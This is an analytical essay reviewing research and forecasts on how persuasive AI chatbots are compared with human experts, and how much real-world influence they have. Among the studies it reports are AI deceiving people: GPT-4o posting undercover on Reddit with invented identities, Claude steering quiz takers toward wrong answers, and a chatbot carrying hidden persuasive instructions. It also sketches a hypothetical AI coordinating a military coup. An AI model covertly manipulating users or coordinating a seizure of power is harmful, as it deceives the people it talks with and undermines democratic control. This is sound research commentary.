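All three developers gained on Grok 4, including on the immigration question. But each change has a margin of error of about 5, and if Grok 4 scored low by chance in November, that would have improved all three leads. In the November experiment, every chatbot also had to argue against the participant's existing view, unlike in August. And Gemini 2.5 Flash was a smaller, cheaper model than Gemini 3, so Google's gain may not be entirely due to the newer generation.

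The size of the gain also depends on the instructions. With the plain instruction and both policy questions combined, OpenAI's lead over Grok 4 grew from 2.3 with GPT-4.1 to 10.0 with GPT-5. With the fact-heavy instruction, both OpenAI models trailed Grok 4 by nearly 3, so GPT-5 showed no progress over GPT-4.1. Researchers who test a new model with instructions tuned on the previous generation may therefore underestimate how persuasive it is.

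Linch gives another reason to distrust small differences between models. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o's written arguments ranked at about the 78th percentile against human arguments like those on a Reddit debating forum. When researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o on the forum itself, its accounts reached about the 98th percentile, helped by invented identities such as a trauma counsellor. The two tests measured success differently, but the same model scored higher when it was used differently.

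Premise 3 is therefore generally true, but not always. Successive models from one developer have usually become more persuasive, but a newer model can persuade less than an older one from a rival. Scale probably contributes a slow, steady gain. Post-training can contribute much more in a few months, but its effect depends on what the developer chooses to reward. If a company trained its next model to give both sides of political questions or to refuse one-sided persuasion, that model might be more capable overall but less persuasive. None of the seven models that Chen and colleagues tested showed much sign of such training. The researchers describe only one conversation in which a model, a version of Claude, declined to argue for the side it was given.

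## How AI compares with skilled human persuaders

Premise 4 is that AI may come to persuade better than the best human persuaders. In February 2019, Project Debater, an IBM system built to debate, argued that governments should subsidise preschools, and the champion debater Harish Natarajan argued against it. After a rapid 25-minute exchange, the audience gave Natarajan the victory (Fortune, 2019).

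In the 2019 debate on subsidies, Natarajan beat Project Debater under a rule that gave the win to whoever changed more minds. Support for subsidies fell from 79% to 62%, and opposition rose from 13% to 30%. The rule favoured Natarajan, because 87% of the audience did not already agree with him and only 21% did not already agree with the machine. One debate is also a tiny sample. According to Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans*, Project Debater had won one debate in 2018 and almost tied another. Although the machine changed fewer minds in 2019, 58% of the audience thought it had done more to enrich their knowledge, and only 20% thought Natarajan had.

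### Forum posts, debates and quizzes

In 2024 Anthropic compared the persuasiveness of three generations of its Claude models with that of human writers. Nearly 4,000 people read arguments on 28 less polarising topics and rated their agreement, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude 3 AI is almost as good as a human at persuading*. Each generation was more persuasive than the last, and arguments by the most capable model, Claude 3 Opus, were about as persuasive as the human ones. The human writers were ordinary participants rather than professional persuaders.

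OpenAI compared its models with human persuaders using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The models wrote replies to old posts, and human raters scored the persuasiveness of these replies and of real human replies from the forum from 1 to 5. A model's "percentile" is the probability that a random reply from the model scores higher than a random human reply. The first four figures below come from OpenAI's *o1 system card* of September 2024, and the last two come from its December 2024 revision and the *o3-mini system card*.

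| Model | Percentile among human replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 |
| o1-mini | 69.5 |
| o1-preview | 81.8 |
| o1 | 80 to 90 |
| o3-mini | 80 to 90 |

A score at the 80th percentile means that one human reply in five is more persuasive than the model's. OpenAI reserved "clear superhuman performance" for scores above the 95th percentile and concluded that none of these models outperformed top human writers.

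The raters judged only how persuasive a reply looked, not whether it changed anyone's opinion. GPT-4o did less well when OpenAI measured opinions directly. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compares GPT-4o's political articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The AI versions were no more persuasive overall, though they did better in three of twelve cases.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and three colleagues had participants debate either a human or GPT-4 live. Some opponents knew personal details about the participant, such as age and politics. GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human opponents when it had these details. Without them, its lead was small enough to be due to chance, but with about 300 people in each comparison, the study could easily have missed a modest real lead.

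These human opponents had little reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders when a quiz taker chose the answer they were pushing. Quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. On each question, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person tried to steer them towards the right answer or the wrong one.

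| Persuader | Quiz takers who followed it to the right answer | Quiz takers who followed it to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% |

Claude's lead over human persuaders was larger when it was misleading people. Its wrong advice cut their accuracy by about 15 percentage points compared with people who took the quiz alone, roughly twice the drop that human persuaders caused. But a second model, DeepSeek v3, did not significantly outdo the humans overall. Claude's lead also started at about 13 points and shrank by a point with each question, which would leave it about 4 points ahead by the tenth.

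### Why an average of zero is misleading

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, including the GPT-4 debates and the Claude quiz, with 17,422 participants in total. On average, AI was more persuasive than humans by 0.02 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is half a point.

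The average combines very different comparisons. Five of the 12 used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used a single written message instead of a conversation. Differences between the studies, rather than chance, accounted for about 76% of the variation in results, so the average describes few of the individual studies well. In the analysis, model, format and topic together explained most of the disagreement, but with only 12 results, almost any such combination would fit fairly closely.

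The review's search for studies ended on 22 May 2025. Its null result is good evidence that AI had no general advantage over human persuaders in the first years of ChatGPT, but weak evidence about how persuasive a 2026 model is in a long conversation.

Unlike the work described above, *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against experts in live argument. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, took part in 100 formal written debates against 20 experienced debaters, with five people judging each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth among the 21 contestants. Judges generally gave it higher marks than the humans for clarity and confidence, but about the same marks for evidence and convincingness. In five years, AI had gone from losing to one champion in front of an audience to winning about half the time against experienced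 debaters in writing.

### Newer models against champions and canvassers

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested newer models under harder conditions in four experiments spanning 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The first three experiments again measured agreement before and after a conversation about one of ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. Software matched participants at random with an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control chatbot, and nobody told them which kind of partner they had. Partners took turns writing for up to ten rounds, and conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes.

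| Human persuaders | Background | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Recruited online | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | Laypeople who came through a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 5.9 |

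The debaters could choose their issues and research them beforehand. They each held about five practice conversations and competed for bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers received the issues a week in advance and earned £140 an hour.

Champion debaters outperformed random laypeople by 3.6 points, but AI outperformed the debaters by a larger margin.

Dropouts do not explain AI's lead. In the first two experiments, participants with a human partner were slightly more likely to quit before the final rating, and those who stayed may have been unusual. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore calculated worst-case limits on the lead, in effect discarding enough of the most persuaded people from the AI group to make the dropout rates equal, and found that AI was still more persuasive.

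Unlike the humans, the models had instructions to rely on facts and evidence, which was the best strategy in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Human persuaders in the first experiment got no feedback on how persuasive they had been.

In the second experiment, a coaching tool gave the debaters that feedback. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and see what the AI would have written at important moments in their conversations. Coaching did not significantly improve their performance. They may already have been close to their limit, or they may have learned what to write without being able to write it faster.

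### Whether speed is an unfair advantage

To test the second explanation, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the message length and reply speed of the debaters in the first experiment, who had averaged 51 words a message and taken about 92 seconds to reply. These limits cut the AI's factual claims by about two thirds, and it only tied with the coached debaters.

A debater who writes 51 words in 92 seconds produces about 33 words a minute. Most adults can read a 51-word message in under 15 seconds, so the reader spends most of the conversation waiting. A chatbot presents several times as much argument in the same time.

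The experiments may have exaggerated this difference. To keep AI-generated text out of the human messages, the software disabled copying and pasting for everyone. Human persuaders also could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker who texts voters can paste in a prepared paragraph about pensions, and a canvasser on a doorstep, speaking at around 150 words a minute, could say 230 words in 92 seconds. Most of the experts therefore had to type instead of persuading people the way they usually do.

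Outside the laboratory, however, nobody will slow chatbots down to make the comparison fair. If a person has 15 minutes for an online conversation about immigration, the better persuader is the one who can change their views more in that time. Replying quickly with relevant facts is part of being good at text chat, just as calculating quickly is part of being good at speed chess. Speed therefore counts toward Premise 4, which is about who persuades better.

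The tie does not support the idea that AI has found arguments that would never occur to a skilled person, or that it has some special hold over its readers. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and humans was only about a point and may have been chance. This adjustment cannot establish what caused the difference, since a persuader who makes many claims probably differs in other ways too. However, the slowed AI may not have been at its best, because it was still following a strategy that researchers had picked for its success in long messages. A different strategy might suit 51 words better.

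Liu and colleagues' quiz suggests confidence as another explanation. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14, but word count did not reliably predict success once the researchers considered several features of the text together, whereas the density of words such as "completely" and "totally" did. Confidence may matter more in a quiz, where the persuader mainly needs to seem to know the answer, than in an argument about values. But it cannot fully explain even the quiz results, because DeepSeek used such words more often than Claude and persuaded less.

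If AI is more persuasive than experts mostly because it writes faster, future models can extend that lead only by choosing or using facts better, because readers could not keep up with even faster writing.

### Donations to Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can change a rating without giving anything up. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers about the charity Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to it. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, so the task was familiar to them.

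AI increased the share of the bonus that participants donated by 14.7 percentage points more than the canvassers did, or about 15p more per participant. In the June version of the paper, the gap had been 10.8 points, because AI increased both the share of people who gave anything (by 6 points more than the canvassers did) and the average gift among donors (by about 13p more).

This result is harder to dismiss than the attitude ratings, because earlier research had found that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. A lead in changing opinions might not have carried over to behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore instructed Claude to explain what a single donation achieves, a strategy that had previously worked for prompting action. Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to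 talk to, so its advantage extended beyond facts.

However, the stakes were very small. Giving away 50p of a £1 bonus that participants had only just received is unlike setting up a monthly payment. Professional fundraisers may be much better than AI at getting people to make that larger commitment, which this experiment did not test.

### What remained after ten months

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the participants back. A median of ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments, AI's persuasive effect had fallen by about 85%, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect by about 95%, from 7.3 points to 0.4.

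AI's lead therefore shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. The human effect was by then so close to zero that the ratio between the two effects means little, although it rose from less than two to nearly five. The team registered a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for the follow-up, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who ignore it.

When participants from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus a median of four and a half months later, the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave. AI is better than experts at winning an argument on the day, but a single conversation with it does not seem to change people's views or habits for long. Repeated conversations might, but these experiments did not test that.

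### Speech, paid readers and trusted people

AI would lose much of its speed advantage in speech, because a chatbot cannot usefully talk faster than people can listen. In OpenAI's 2024 tests with more than 3,800 Americans, spoken conversations with GPT-4o shifted opinions 65% as far as conversations with a human, and its audio clips shifted them 78% as far as human recordings. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4o, so these figures cannot show that people are still more persuasive in speech. It is also unclear how much a face or a voice helps. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and attentive, non-judgmental listening did not make video calls more persuasive.

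Paying participants could also favour AI. They earned about £12 an hour, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed a check on whether they were engaging with the task, so participants had reason to read a long message full of statistics. Someone reading on a bus may stop at the second paragraph, and the debater's 51 words might be more persuasive there.

Participants also did not know whether they were talking to a machine. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) found that people who know or suspect that AI is involved are more critical of its arguments. But being more critical may not protect them, since Hackenburg and colleagues point to evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive.

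Averages are also weak evidence about the best individuals, who are strictly the subject of premise 4. The team aimed for about 1,000 conversations with each group of humans, or about 18 for each of the 56 debaters. If final ratings vary by about 11 points after adjusting for the first ones, an individual debater's score has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, which is larger than AI's lead over the group. One or two of the debaters could be as persuasive as AI, and 18 conversations each would not reliably identify them.

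The debaters' training may also have affected their results, because debaters learn to impress judges, and here they had to win over the person they were arguing with. The experiments also didn't test salespeople closing deals or politicians speaking to supporters. A broadcaster like Coughlin, who built an audience of millions over several years, had advantages that a stranger in a chat window lacks.

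Friends and relatives may be the most important group researchers have left out. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts. A friend can mention what happened to your mother when she needed the benefit a politician wants to cut, and you have years of evidence about whether this friend exaggerates.

In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude quickly lost trust when people recognized that it was wrong. After staying at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, people followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. For human persuaders in the same situation, the rate barely fell, from 60.0% to 59.1%. Even then, Claude was about as persuasive as the humans, who were paid to persuade.

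## Whether greater persuasive capability brings greater influence

In the contests between AI and human experts, researchers paid people to stay in the conversation. A campaign has to find its own audience, so its influence depends on more than the skill of its persuader. As a rough model, four quantities multiply together:

influence = people reached × share who engage × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

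Premises 3 and 4 concern only the effect of each conversation. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 1% of them talk to its chatbot. The chatbot wins over 10% of those, and half of the converts still hold their new view on election day. The campaign gains 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 500 votes. The table shows the result when one or two of these invented figures change.

| Campaign | Engage | Won over | Still persuaded on election day | Votes gained |
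|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1% | 10% | 50% | 500 |
| Better model | 1% | 15% | 50% | 750 |
| Better model, voters tired of campaign chatbots | 0.5% | 15% | 50% | 375 |
| Older model, more willing voters | 5% | 10% | 50% | 2,500 |

The better model is half as persuasive again, but the campaign still loses votes if the response rate halves.

A 50% rise in any factor, whether reach or persuasive skill, raises the total by 50%, but reach varies more. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, points out that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even ten times as persuasive as average ones. The later version of GPT-4o was 36% more persuasive than the earlier one, and a campaign could match that gain by raising its response rate from 1% to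 1.4%.

A gain in capability also has a larger effect as the audience grows, because the two are multiplied. The better model adds 250 votes when 1% of voters engage and would add 1,250 if 5% did.

### Getting people to talk

Chen, Kalla and colleagues tested how hard it is to find an audience for a chatbot in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with one. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two. At that 0.9% rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and, by the researchers' estimate, 57,000 votes.

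Campaigns that texted voters in 2026 had similar trouble. Tadepalli cites one whose chatbots got a reply from 1.7% of the voters they contacted. Only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand voters contacted. An hour is a demanding standard, though, since most laboratory conversations last less than 15 minutes.

Chatbots can be cost-effective even when response rates are low. Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with YouTube video advertisements, and Simon cites this comparison as a sign that persuasion has become very cheap. But the result depends on an assumption about how much of the effect persists outside a survey.

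In a survey experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot and a video each raised support for an immigration policy by about 5 percentage points, measured a month later. They asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would remain if people saw it as a YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used 1% because field experiments have usually found campaign effects close to zero. At that rate, the advertisement persuades 0.05% of viewers, and at 5 cents a view, each vote costs $100. With the median answer, it would persuade 0.7% of viewers and each vote would cost about $7. They did not discount the chatbot's effect, so the video could easily be the cheaper way to win votes.

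Persuasive effects also fade, which reduces total influence further. On a scale combining three immigration policies, the chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 points to 0.206 in five weeks, so 57% of it remained. Ten months after the contests with human experts, about 15% of AI's effect remained. A campaign can avoid much of this loss by holding its conversations in the last week before the vote, but a government that wants to change people's beliefs permanently cannot.

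Newer models have raised only one of the four factors, the effect per conversation. Nobody has shown that voters have become more willing to reply.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people quickly noticed. A company that wanted to influence its users could be subtler, and Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well that would work.

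The researchers built a chatbot service, with web search and a phone app, and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For the first four weeks the chatbot behaved normally, so that people could get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some users had a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others kept the normal version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

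The eight weeks moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved it by 0.36. On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, the eight weeks shifted opinion by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the conversation shifted it by 21 points.

Most of the tenfold difference comes from three losses, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of each. Among endline respondents, the hidden instructions raised the share who ever received the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Users who received it moved by 0.068 standard deviations on average. The average movement was 0.14 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey.

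| Step | Multiply by | Effect left (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| One open conversation, measured at once | | 0.36 |
| About half of users never receive the argument | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| A passing remark replaces a whole conversation | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| The effect fades before the final survey | 0.49 | 0.03 |

The last two multipliers are uncertain because the 0.14 has a margin of error of about 0.1 and people who discussed money or work that day may differ from other users. Still, lack of exposure seems to explain only a factor of two. The remarks were weak, with a median of 54 words naming basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

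After five weeks, only a third of the users with the hidden instructions had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested questions about money on the home page, which raised the share to 60%. Even so, the chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations.

Repeated persuasion did not appear to have a cumulative effect either. The third of users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for persuasion had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded. This is some evidence against the fear that a chatbot could greatly change people's views in steps too small to notice, although even the top third averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations in eight weeks.

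Users of the modified chatbot rated it slightly more biased than users of the normal one rated theirs, and they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it significantly less during the experiment, but the researchers were paying them for ten conversations a week.

A determined company could do more than Velez and colleagues, who changed only the chatbot's instructions. It could also train its model to persuade, which has produced large gains in other experiments. But Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

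### Votes and signatures

People are harder to persuade in elections because they already know the candidates. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American trials, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, support shifted by about 10 points when the model argued for the candidate a person liked less.

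These effects are larger than those video advertisements usually have. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that they were still present, though weaker, a month later, but that the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. Someone who rates one candidate at 80 and raises their rating of the other from 10 to 20 will still vote the same way, but the same 10 points could matter much more to a person who rates the two candidates 50 and 45.

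Getting people to act may require a different skill from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults for the AI Security Institute. Models talked with people for about seven minutes about a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they opened the petition's page and entered a name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with conversations on a neutral topic.

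The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the strategies raised signatures the most, by 23.7 points. The models changed attitudes mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, but they increased signing mostly among people who already had.

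Across models and strategies, the size of the effect on attitudes did not predict the size of the effect on signing a petition. The experiments had only 15 and eight conditions, so they could have missed a moderate link. But if the two effects are unrelated, much of the evidence for premise 3 is of little use for predicting behaviour, because researchers usually compare model generations by how far they move opinions. Signing also takes little effort, and researchers had again paid the participants to listen.

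### The missing effects

Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, somebody should have seen it work by now. In the 2026 American midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly. Successful Republican persuasion should have produced a late swing toward Republicans, but polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. Foreign influence operations have also done poorly. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on such operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread.

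This is good evidence against effects of several percentage points, but it could not reveal small ones. AI-made campaign videos are advertisements, and campaign advertisements have small effects whoever makes them. If a campaign texted every voter in a state, 1.7% replied, and the chatbot won over a tenth of those, the campaign would gain 0.17% of the electorate. That gain could decide a very close race, but it would be too small to detect when the polling error is four points.

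Linch, writing for Forethought in October 2026, also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and places AI's persuasive ability somewhere between that of a median human and a median professional. Linch's definition of persuasion includes capturing attention and building relationships, so an AI that argues brilliantly but has no visible effects because it cannot get anyone to listen counts as a poor persuader. Simon treats attention as a separate bottleneck and reaches much the same practical conclusion, that AI's influence will stay limited for the foreseeable future.

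Better models will not remove the attention bottleneck if it lies outside the model. But if getting attention is a skill, later generations could improve at it, and they would then attract more attention as well as persuade better. The experiments on model generations do not settle which is true, because their participants had already agreed to talk.

Slow adoption may also explain some of the missing effects. Only a few campaigns used chatbots to text voters in 2026. Similarly, a study of radio's influence on American votes in 1923 would have found little, because few homes had a set.

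The most serious objection to Tadepalli and Simon is that many people now start these conversations themselves. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, a 2026 analysis by the newsletter Free Systems, found that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May, about the same share as home furnishing. Holding a primary raised the share by about 20%. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half produced an explanation.

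Velez and colleagues cite a later Anthropic count, from the last week of September, in which 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting and 5.75% touched on politics, policy or social issues more broadly. At those rates, a person who has ten conversations a week would have one about elections about every 20 weeks and one that touches on a political or social issue about every 12 days.

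A chatbot may influence people without being told to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated everyday requests for information and advice to five models and found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of popular human comments on the same questions. The study counted logical arguments and encouragement as techniques, so a good teacher would also score close to 100%, and it did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. To shift an election result, the replies would have to change minds and lean the same way across many users.

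Conversations about contests that voters know little about are probably the most likely to matter. In 2026, some Americans photographed their ballots and asked a chatbot to help fill them in. A voter who does this for a county council race already provides the engagement that Chen and colleagues had to pay for, often has no settled opinion, and may vote before the effect fades.

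## Forecasts of superhuman persuasion and possible limits

Chatbots have had little visible influence on elections so far, but several forecasters expect later models to persuade better than anyone alive. AI already beats champion debaters in one kind of test, so nobody can judge these forecasts without an exact definition of superhuman persuasion. Linch sorts persuaders into four tiers:

1. **Median human:** an ordinary person.
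2. **Median professional:** a typical salesperson making a sale, or a typical diplomat in a negotiation.
3. **Peak human:** the best people in each field, such as Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai in diplomacy and Bill Clinton in face-to-face politics.
4. **Superhuman:** meaningfully better than the peak tier on several important dimensions.

Winning one test is not enough for the fourth tier. Even a model that met OpenAI's bar for superhuman performance on Reddit replies could lose to one human reply in twenty. The 2026 contests with debaters and canvassers were much harder, but they covered only short text conversations between strangers. Politicians and diplomats also build alliances over years and choose whom to talk to and when. Linch puts the AI of mid-2026 between the professional and peak tiers in the laboratory, and one tier lower in the real world.

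Superhuman persuasion does not require mind control either. Linch distinguishes it from "cognitive exploits", inputs that would hijack a person's thinking the way malicious code hijacks a program. An AI much better than Clinton at politics would still fail to win over many voters. In a post from October 2026 that Tadepalli reproduces, Elon Musk predicted that super-persuasive AI would "one-shot" many people, perhaps including himself. He seems to have meant something closer to an exploit. Even *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, which rates AI's potential very highly, does not claim that AI could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3.

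### Forecasts from 2020 to 2026

Kokotajlo wrote *Persuasion Tools* (2020) when chatbots could barely hold a conversation. He expected progress in language models to improve persuasion more than most skills, and thought persuasion might improve a lot before AI reached general intelligence. But he expected the improvement to be gradual and defences to improve alongside it, so public reasoning would get worse, but not massively. He gave a 5% chance that the problem would prove more important than AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

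Barnes made a more exact forecast in 2021. *Risks from AI persuasion* defines three capabilities and estimates the chance that each would be technically possible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans.

| Capability | What the AI achieves with about half of the people who try it | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuasion | After a talk of any length, and a warning that it may lie, they trust it above all other sources for the next few days | 15% |
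| Companion | After some months, they have an emotional bond with it, and it sways their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | They turn to it for advice before their friends and let it filter their news | 30% |

Barnes called these numbers "very made-up". The definitions have remained more useful than the numbers because they are based on whom people trust afterwards. The experiments with debaters and canvassers measured only small donations and opinions on single issues.

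In October 2023, Altman forecast in a single sentence on social media, without giving reasons, that superhuman persuasion would come "well before" superhuman general intelligence. More than a year later, the research review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) still called it unclear whether language models could be significantly more persuasive than people.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents its forecast as a month-by-month story. One of its two endings puts the strongest kind of persuasion, "Superhuman Politicking", in November 2027, after AI has overtaken the best human AI researchers.

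In December 2026, Linch also judged it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion would arrive before fully automated AI research. New evidence that AI was speeding up AI research had made full automation seem likely to arrive sooner, while nothing about persuasion had changed.

### Altman's ordering and the results in mathematics

Altman forecast that AI would become superhuman at persuasion before it became superhuman at general intelligence. AI is not yet superhuman at general intelligence, so the forecast could still come true. On a loose reading it already has, because AI beat champion debaters in text chat while it still fell short of people at much other work.

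On Linch's definition, the evidence so far points against Altman's forecast. AI has settled mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. It has done nothing comparable in persuasion, such as winning an election that no human campaigner could have won or ending a conflict that every diplomat had failed to end. Mathematics is only one part of general intelligence, so this doesn't refute Altman, but persuasion now seems less likely to be one of the easier skills for AI to take to a superhuman level.

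The LessWrong discussion *slightly super persuasion will do* offers an evolutionary reason to expect AI to become superhuman at mathematics before persuasion. Our ancestors' survival depended on persuading each other, so natural selection made humans good at it. Human brains did not evolve to prove theorems, which our ancestors had no need to do, so mathematicians should be easier for an AI to surpass.

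Another reason is that feedback on persuasion is harder to get than feedback on formal proofs. A computer can check a proof quickly and with certainty, so a model can attempt millions of them in training without involving anybody, whereas practicing persuasion requires a listener. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats at $20 an hour, about 530 times as many conversations as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model. That cost is not much of an obstacle for a large company. But people can report only what they think just after a chat, which Barnes pointed out is a poor guide to what they will believe or do later. A model trained on such reports would get better at producing effects like those in the 2026 experiments, most of which had disappeared ten months later.

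### Why there may be room above the best humans

Kokotajlo thought there was plenty of room for improvement, because some strategies may work well only after more trial and error than one person can manage. If a canvasser succeeds with 10% of people and a small change of wording would raise that to 11%, detecting the improvement reliably would take about 30,000 conversations, half with each wording. The professional canvassers in the 2026 experiments had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. A chatbot with a million conversations a day could run the test in under an hour and then test another change. Ten such improvements would double the success rate if they added up. Advertisers' experience suggests they would not add up neatly, since so many of the lessons learned in advertising stopped applying.

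An AI might also surpass every human persuader by combining existing styles of persuasion, since different people respond to different persuaders. Suppose ten gifted persuaders can each win over 20% of the public, and that a person's openness to one is independent of their openness to the others. Then 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, of people are open to at least one. An AI that could imitate all ten, and choose the right one for each listener, would far outdo any of them. Both the independence and the AI's ability to choose are doubtful. Stubborn people probably resist most persuaders, and personal information about listeners added less than half a point to persuasion in the 2025 experiments, so models were not yet good at choosing the right style for each person.

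Barnes regarded time as the main bottleneck on persuasion. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, despite all the money campaigns spent, but Barnes suspected that spouses and friends change people's views much more. Unlike a campaign, which can't give each voter a friend, an AI company could give everyone a companion or an assistant. Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot had almost no effect, which counts against the idea that such AIs would be persuasive. However, the chatbot rarely touched on the chosen topic, and probably few users felt about it as they would about a partner.

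By October 2025, Altman's worry had shifted. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, he described a single model that talks with the whole world, keeps learning from those conversations, and subtly convinces people of something without anyone intending it. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade.

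An AI also has an advantage in coordinating people. For example, each of five generals might be willing to join a coup only if he expects the other four to join. An AI that talks to all five at about the same time can tell each one that the others have agreed. None of them has to change his values or his view of the government, and the message becomes true once all five believe it. Human plotters can do this too, but they have to travel between the generals, remember what each has heard, and hope that no two of them talk to each other before the plan is ready.

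### Binder's argument from mutually beneficial deals

All of these advantages involve getting people to think something they otherwise would not, but *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that a persuader can do very well without that. The easiest way to get people to do something is to find an action that benefits both them and the persuader, and show them true evidence that it benefits them. An AI that was superhumanly good at finding such actions would be superhumanly persuasive even if it never lied or played on anyone's emotions. Honest deals therefore set a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, since manipulation could only add to it.

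Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democratic leader in the US Senate in the 1950s. The position had little formal power, and the two previous leaders had lost their seats. But Johnson learned what every senator wanted and treated all 203 committee seats as potential trades. Many senators disliked and distrusted him but dealt with him anyway, because they knew he could get them what they wanted and might stop if they crossed him.

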